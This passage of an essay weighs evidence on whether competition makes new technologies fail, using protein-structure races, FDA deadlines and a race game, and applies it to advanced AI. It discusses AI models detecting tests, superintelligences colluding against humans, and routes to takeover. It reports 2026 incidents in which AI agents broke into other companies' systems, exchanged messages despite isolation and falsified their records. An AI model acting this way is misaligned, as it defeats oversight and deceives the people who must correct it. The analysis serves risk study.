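The general formula comes from the same balancing. With n teams, a tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also costs the team ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

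s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety therefore falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. Safety increases with µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If the teams differ widely in skill, skipping a precaution seldom changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues derive separate formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. In the second case, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.5. It can choose a safety level of 0.4 without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety level below 0.2, which would make winning worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2.

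These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for a few combinations:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

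Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close has a reason to hurry. But it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own, as in the second row, where enmity is low.

In the model, extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Only weak teams then cut their safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With enmity at 0.5 and µ, the importance of capability, at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

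The model explains why teams that all want to avoid a disaster might still make one likely, but it isn't evidence that they do. In the model, a team without rivals always chooses perfect safety, so competition causes every disaster by assumption. The model also leaves out dangers that builders don't know about, because a team's choice of s can't reflect them. De Havilland, for example, thought the Comet's cabin was safe. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI arms race* also objected that teams need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. Where that is true, caution and speed conflict less than the score c − s implies.

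### Races to publish protein structures

The best measurements come from structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these structures. It records when each team collected its data and submitted its result, and includes scores for how detailed the data are and how well the structure fits them. The two economists could therefore measure both haste and quality without relying on anyone's opinion.

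The economists studied 20,434 proteins whose structures were new to the archive. They couldn't observe how worried each team was about being beaten, so they used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would receive. Structures with more predicted citations should attract more rivals. Those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely than those at the 10th to be in a race visible in the archive, in which a second team had already submitted its version when the first came out. Teams also finished the highly ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, on work that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

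Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size reduced the quality gap by only a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which receive public money to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less to lose if somebody beats them. If difficulty explained the whole gap, quality should have fallen as steeply with importance in these groups as in others. It fell less steeply, and these groups spent longer on the more important proteins. Subtracting the changes in these groups from those in the others leaves a gap of 0.4 standard deviations in quality and more than four months in time, which is a fair estimate of the effect of competition.

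Structures that ended up in a detected race were only about 0.02 standard deviations worse than the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Hill and Stein reply that the fear of a rival is what matters, and that actual races measure it badly because a team may fear a rival that doesn't exist. This is plausible, but it means the main result relies on predicted citations as a stand-in for fear, and the predictions account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in structures' citation rankings.

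A survey experiment supports the fear explanation. The economists asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told some that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. Those told that a rival was likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also scored 3.4 per cent lower on an index of planned checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Researchers in most of the other fields surveyed gave similar answers. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. The true effect on checking could be larger, because scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

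Working fast did not in itself lower quality. The structural-genomics groups took about seven months on average, compared with about 20 for everyone else, and their structures scored slightly better. Their proteins were simpler and they seldom had to write a paper, but an organisation set up to work quickly can evidently avoid the loss of quality that comes from racing rivals.

Other teams later solved many of the same proteins again, which closed about three quarters of the quality gap between the rushed work and what less competitive scientists would have produced. But a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

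The reward for winning was fairly modest. A companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025), found that teams that lost a race received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winners. If scientists rush to avoid that loss, a company that expects the winner to take most of a market has a much stronger reason to rush.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

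The FDA, the American drug regulator, has no competitor when it reviews a medicine, so its record shows what schedule pressure can do without a rival. Under a 1992 law, drug companies help pay for the reviews and the agency works to deadlines. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

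Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and his colleagues found that approvals had begun to bunch just before the deadlines. Between 1993 and 2004 the agency was 2.7 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as in the two months after, according to Harvard Magazine. The trade publication MM+M reports that 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline later showed serious safety problems, compared with 3 per cent of 216 others.

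Reviewers may decide the easy cases early, which would leave the doubtful drugs for the last weeks. Carpenter therefore also compared drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved in the months after it, which had presumably been difficult cases too. The Harvard News Office (2008) quotes him as saying that the last-minute drugs were still two to three times as likely to be withdrawn over safety concerns. This comparison is fairer but could still be biased, because reviewers who let a deadline pass may have noticed something worrying and taken the time to resolve it.

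FDA officials disputed the data, saying that the researchers had misclassified some of the drugs. Carpenter's group reanalysed the drugs and still found an association. A few misclassified drugs could change the result substantially, because the percentages imply only about 14 drugs with serious problems in the last-minute group and six or seven in the other. If five of the 14 belonged in the other group, the ratio between the two groups' rates would drop from more than four to less than two. The study is reasonable evidence that deadlines let some errors through, but it doesn't reliably show how many.

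### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of strangers played an online game in which each ran a technology company. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. The safe choice moved a player forward one step, while the unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more for that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, or 50 in a tie.

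The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With the maximum at 90 per cent, two players who were always safe would expect about 59 units each, and two who were always unsafe about 7. But a player whose rival was always safe would win the whole prize by choosing unsafe development in one round of nine, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. Players therefore had a strong incentive to choose unsafe development occasionally, and many chose it often, even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

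The data supported neither of the hypotheses that the two researchers had registered in advance. Players facing a 60 per cent maximum were no more reckless than those facing 90 per cent, and a separate test of people's appetite for risk did not predict who would be unsafe.

They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in their main analysis. For a player who was level in the race and had just made a safe choice, the odds of making an unsafe choice next were roughly 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just made one. This is the more convincing result because it appeared however they set up the analysis.

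The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in another version of the analysis. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates instead link a bigger lead to more risk-taking. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these findings are exploratory and don't establish cause, and that every player had a rival. The game can therefore suggest how people react to each other in a race, but not whether they would have been more careful alone.

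### When competition makes things safer

Competition can also discourage carelessness. Customers may avoid a dangerous product, and a court can make its manufacturer pay damages. Airlines are a good test because passengers care a great deal about crashes. In 1978 Congress freed American airlines to compete on fares and routes, and their accident rate kept falling. Better aircraft and federal safety rules probably explain much of the decline, but fiercer competition did not reverse it.

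Profitability seems to matter more than rivalry itself. The economist Nancy Rose showed in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) that less profitable American airlines, particularly smaller ones, tended to have more accidents. Competition could raise accident rates by reducing profits, but so could a recession or higher fuel prices.

Evidence from English hospitals suggests that the effect of rivalry depends on what the rivals compete over. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts partly on price, and the economist Carol Propper and her colleagues found that death rates after heart attacks were higher where competition was stronger. From 2006 the government fixed prices and let patients choose their hospital. Propper and other colleagues found that death rates then fell more where patients had more choice, though critics have questioned how much of the fall competition caused. A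 likely explanation is that buyers in the 1990s could easily compare prices and waiting times but not the quality of care.

That condition is often missing when a technology is new. Airlines bought the 737 MAX without knowing what MCAS could do, and parents could not tell Cutter's polio vaccine from a safe one. In both cases the penalty came after people had died, so it could only make later products safer.

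A monopoly does not prevent serious errors either. The Soviet state ran the Chernobyl nuclear power station, where a reactor exploded in April 1986, and no competing electricity company was pressing it to hurry. Because of a design fault, the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power when operators inserted them to shut it down. Soviet engineers had seen this happen at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected the fault. The night crew was under some schedule pressure because the test it was carrying out had already been delayed for hours, but secrecy and the bad design can explain most of the disaster. A commercial rival might have helped by giving customers an alternative.

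### How large the effect is

None of these studies counted disastrous first attempts, so any figure for those is a guess. The protein result gives a rough idea. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and that a product fails if it falls below some fixed standard. Lowering average quality by 0.4 standard deviations would then have these effects:

| Failure rate without strong competition | With strong competition |
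|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 33% | 49% |

By this estimate, rivalry roughly doubles the failure rate when failures are fairly uncommon and raises it by about half when they are common. Carpenter found a similar two- to threefold difference in withdrawals, though it came from deadlines, and the agreement could be a coincidence. A doubling is serious, but novelty has a much larger effect. New rockets have recently failed on their first flights about 14 times as often as rockets in general.

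The effect also varies with the stakes. For proteins that interested few people, competitive laboratories produced structures about as good as those of the structural-genomics groups, and a gap in quality appeared only as the expected fame increased. Rivalry probably does most harm where being first brings large rewards, skipping a check saves much time, and customers can't see the difference in quality until later. It should matter least for errors that nobody suspects, such as the assumption about lithium-7 before Castle Bravo, because a team with no rivals has no particular reason to look for them either.

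## What the record implies for advanced AI, and what it does not

The case against racing to build advanced AI combines four claims:

1. New complex technologies often fail the first time people put them to real use.
2. Rivalry makes such failures more likely.
3. People understand advanced AI less well than engineers understood most earlier technologies.
4. The first serious failure of advanced AI may leave nobody able to try again.

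Engineering history moderately supports the claims about failure and rivalry. Nearly half of new rockets fail on their first flight, and competition may roughly double the rate of error. Researchers who reject the conclusion mostly dispute how much people can learn from weaker AI systems before building one that could overpower them.

### Earning trust in small steps

Historical failure rates come largely from people who could recover from failure. When the stakes are higher, people can rehearse in safer conditions first, which is how Carlsmith explains the success of the Moon landing.

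Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, expect organisations to introduce AI in the same way. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in minor roles before anybody gave it important ones. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they put it in charge of anything dangerous.

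Their own essay describes a flawed system that passed its early tests. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's tests partly because the test data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of the cases.

The 2026 break-ins are a harder problem for this view. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to Hugging Face, so giving the agents more important work gradually would not have prevented the break-ins. Organisations also don't always shut down a misbehaving system at once, as OpenAI's response to the June alarm showed.

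### Can regulators stop the race?

Companies often sacrifice safety when they race, and Narayanan and Kapoor think governments know how to stop this. American steamboat owners, meatpackers and mine operators all cut corners while other people suffered the consequences. Once regulators made the companies pay for poor safety, they no longer had an incentive to cut corners. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that caution helped Waymo beat Cruise and Uber, though a handful of companies is weak evidence.

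The weakness in this reply is that regulation took so long. Steamboat boilers had been exploding for more than three decades before Congress gave inspectors effective powers in 1852. Regulators learned from a long series of disasters, which was possible only because society could recover from each one. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators have been slow with social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a product.

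They also expect most of the danger to come from the use of AI, not its development. But several of the models that broke into other companies' computers in 2026 were still in testing. According to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*, a Romanian news report, Sam Altman said on 14 September that AI companies had written their older safety policies when they worried mainly about releasing a finished model. OpenAI now sets out safety evaluations before training runs that it expects to make its models much more capable. Altman also said that no competitive pressure should justify recklessness. OpenAI had paused some of its training that summer, which gives his statement some support.

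In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the laboratories' behaviour less to rivalry than to optimism and to people growing used to enormous risks. They write that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong with AI on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent, which is at least 10,000 times higher.

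The comparison is a little unfair, since bridge engineers can learn from thousands of bridges and Amodei was guessing. But not knowing the risk is a poor reason to accept a higher one. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about motives, ending the race would remove only part of the danger. That fits the evidence on earlier technologies, where novelty seems to matter more than competition.

### Recipes without a theory

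Yudkowsky compares AI developers to medieval alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but couldn't explain why. He points out in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that even the Chernobyl reactor's designers had a written theory of why it should not explode. A footnote more politely compares AI developers to early metallurgists, who mixed and heated metals and recorded what happened but couldn't predict an alloy's crystal structure.

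The metallurgists made good steel, so their example supports his critics more than it supports him. NASA's contractors likewise made the F-1 engine reliable largely by trial and error. People can make reliable things they don't fully understand, provided they can test them under the conditions that matter.

AI may be unusually hard to test in this way because a capable model can try to work out whether it is being tested. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, compared this to a spacecraft whose software contains a variable that equals 1 in every test and 0 only when astronauts are on board. Many other calculations depend on the variable, and the engineers cannot read the code. A successful test flight would therefore be weak evidence about how a flight with a crew would go.

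Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings. They also expect better AI to help detect deception. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in the same research, because a developer who spots a dangerous aim early has an ordinary failure to fix. Another commenter asked what would happen after a company caught a dangerous model, since the company would still have competitors and might continue anyway.

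Greater knowledge would not guarantee safety either. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), a talk on superintelligence, opens with the Castle Bravo nuclear test. The bomb's designers misjudged its yield, although they understood atomic nuclei far better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model. The yield still stayed within their worst-case estimate, but nobody has a comparable upper limit for what a superintelligence could do.

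### The Maginot Line and the limits of safe tests

Yudkowsky's main example of a project that got no second try is the Maginot Line. The French had studied the First World War carefully, and he thinks their new forts would easily have held in that war. The forts had underground supply railways and air conditioning. But the high command ignored some war games suggesting that German troops might get through the Ardennes. In May 1940 the Germans reached the Meuse, beyond the forest, within three days and crossed it on the fourth.

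The essay then imagines a French official in 1929 who rejects the warning that France will get only one try. The official's arguments resemble ones that Yudkowsky hears about AI:

| The official's argument | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Soldiers will fight many separate battles, so France will have many tries | France can survive a lost battle but not a lost war |
| France has experience from the last war | That experience made the generals confident of things that were no longer true |
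| The Germans will cross the border one battalion at a time, so France can learn as they come | An invasion can be gradual and still leave no time to rebuild the forts |
| Russia might attack Germany and save France | This is a plan for avoiding defeat, and France gets no second try if it fails |

The AI equivalent of the Russian plan is to build several superintelligences and let them keep one another in check. Yudkowsky replies that the superintelligences could do better for themselves by making a deal that left humans out.

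His central argument is that making a test safe also makes it different from dangerous use. Developers can experiment only on AI that is too weak to kill everybody, and an AI that reasons well will know that it is too weak. Lending someone ten dollars is a bad way to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, because a thief can tell which sum is worth stealing. Philosophers in an ancient Greek city would have the same problem if they tried to choose a future dictator by observing a boy who knew they were watching.

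This is a good reason to think that no test of a superintelligence can be fully representative, but it is weaker evidence that tests must fail. Banks entrust large sums to people who began by handling small ones, and most of those people never steal, partly because auditors and the police would probably catch them. So a great deal depends on whether anyone could still catch and stop a superintelligent AI.

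### Four kinds of decisive advantage

Carlsmith considers this in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He describes four situations in which AI agents could disempower humanity, and thinks some are easier to prevent than others:

| Who could disempower humanity | What might prevent it | How hard that looks to Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| One agent acting alone | Keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single system | Possible, and worth working towards |
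| Several agents acting together | Stopping them from coordinating, and depending less on AI to control other AI | Harder |
| Several agents seizing power separately within a short time | Catching each attempt quickly, since blocking communication isn't enough | Harder still |
| Several agents seizing power separately over a long time | Correcting each attempt before the next | Easier than over a short time |

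But protection against one agent may require others. A company might need a superintelligent AI to defend its computers against a superintelligent hacker, and if people rely on AI for most of their defences, the defenders might together be able to take over. Even agents that never communicate could act at about the same time, for example if a war gave them all an opportunity. Simple tools and AI that only answers questions could do some of the defensive work instead, but Carlsmith doubts that they could do enough of it indefinitely.

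In the Hugging Face attack, agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep agents from coordinating.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked whether calling a problem "one-shot" means anything more than that it could cause extinction. The best answer was that failing a critical try removes the chance to try again. If a first mission fails to deflect an approaching asteroid, there may be time for a second, but a hostile superintelligence could prevent people from building another one. By this standard, a plan that lets people stop a bad system in time makes the try less critical, as well as less likely to fail.

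### Learning enough from weaker systems

Paul Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) accepts that there will be a first critical try but expects developers to learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. Yudkowsky agrees that developers will learn something, so his and Christiano's positions are closer than their tone suggests.

In the 2026 discussion, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, described the remaining disagreement as a quantitative one about how much of what people learn from weak systems will still apply to strong ones. He thinks Yudkowsky's essay offers no way to estimate this. Sam Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is some risk of an irrecoverable disaster at each level of AI capability. But he expects work on weaker systems to lower that risk substantially, depending on how much time developers have, how well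 they use it, and how similar the next systems are. Developers could study the weaker systems and also use them to help with safety research.

Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by comparing the situation to a household that lives by selling paintings. Knowing that sales bring in money doesn't tell the household whether this month's sales will cover the rent. Yudkowsky is asking whether developers will learn enough, and nobody in the exchange had figures that could answer that.

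A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose that developers build five generations of AI, each capable of taking over, and that each has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. If developers learn enough to halve the risk each time, the total is only about 9 per cent. The risk could also grow if new systems become dangerous faster than people learn to control them:

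| Risk in the first generation | Total if the risk stays the same | Total if it halves each time | Total if it grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 9% | 52% |
| 10% | 41% | 18% | 81% |

The lower row shows what would happen if rivalry doubled the risk throughout. The total also depends on the number of generations. At a steady 5 per cent, it would reach 64 per cent after twenty generations, but if the risk kept halving, it would stay below 10 per cent however many generations followed.

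Halving may be optimistic. Rocket makers improve largely by studying failed launches, but nobody could study a failed critical try, so AI developers would have to learn from successes and smaller failures. They may learn little from successes, since the Space Shuttle's 24 safe early missions hardly lowered its risk.

The calculation also assumes that the risk in each generation is independent. If the 5 per cent instead reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether an alignment method works at all on very capable systems, one success would settle the question and the total risk would remain 5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar distinction. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and better measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic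 misalignment a "speculative" risk because research might likewise show that the true risk is zero. It might also show that the true risk is very high, so the uncertainty is more a reason to do the research than to feel safe.

Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic. He thinks developers would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical try if their only other handicap were the usual optimism. He expects more than one such try, and with two, each carrying a one-third risk, the chance of at least one failure would be 56 per cent. Allowing for secrecy, poor understanding and the race, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent if the companies carry on as planned, though he admits he has no good method for calculating this. His overall estimate of disaster is lower because governments might agree on rules that make development safer.

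### An easy problem with no second chance

Some pessimists argue that people could fail at alignment even if it turned out to be fairly easy, citing the steam engine as an example. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot is said to have crashed it into a wall because it had no proper brakes. Pumps don't need brakes, so an engineer in 1765 who knew all about pumps might well have forgotten to put them on the first vehicle, even if any serious fault would have been fatal to the engineer.

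For AI, this could happen in two ways. A method that worked on the last model might fail on the next because of a problem that developers could fix in a week if they still controlled the model. Or developers might know what to do but skip it because a competitor was close behind.

One weakness of the comparison is that Cugnot's vehicle could have been tested safely. It moved at about walking pace, so an engineer whose life depended on it could have tried it in an open field and soon noticed that it lacked brakes. Testing weaker AI models helps in the same way only if they have the same faults as the dangerous ones. Skipping a known precaution is the more familiar failure, as when Boeing designed MCAS without using the plane's second sensor and Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

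### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

Sociologists have long disagreed about whether good management can prevent accidents in complex systems. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that it cannot in systems whose parts affect one another in ways operators can't easily see and in which trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, and the operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water.

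Perrow also warned that safety devices add parts that can fail. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added as a precaution came loose and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel.

Starting in the 1980s, a group at Berkeley including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied organisations that did dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations trained their staff constantly, had backups for important tasks, and let people of any rank stop an operation. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted the planes already in the air to land elsewhere until the crew found the tool, and commended the sailor the next day.

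Both theories are hard to test, because a long run without accidents could result from good management or good luck, and Perrow never said how often accidents should happen. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He had expected this history to support the Berkeley group's theory, but he found a series of alarming near misses that fitted Perrow's more closely.

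Most of the failures among the eight cases were simpler than the ones Perrow had in mind. A crack at the corner of an opening destroyed the Comet, and the MAX depended on a single sensor. The Hugging Face attack was closer to his kind of failure, because many agents interacted in ways that nobody had foreseen. But OpenAI had weeks of warning, so people had time to stop it.

The Berkeley research is a poor guide to unfamiliar technology. The carrier crews operated machines the Navy knew well, and the Navy had learned much of its caution from accidents. In 1954, the US Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft. A laboratory that replaces its models every few months never gains that kind of experience with any one of them. It can still copy some of the crews' habits, such as letting junior staff halt a test and thanking people who report their own mistakes.

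### Accident reports for AI

Altman has proposed that the AI industry learn from its accidents as aviation does. The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026) reports that he told a conference on 15 September that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". He named the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Transportation Safety Board as models.

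The Board is strong partly because it is independent. It investigates accidents but does not write the rules, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The United States also collects reports of near misses in aviation. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached other airlines. In 1976 the government set up a confidential reporting system run by NASA, so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

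A similar system for AI would probably have helped in 2026, when any of the four laboratories that used Irregular could have warned the others by reporting promptly.

But aviation became safe through crashes as well as near misses, and regulators grounded the MAX only after a second crash. Only near misses would help with a critical try. Investigators would also need records they could trust, and OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their records.
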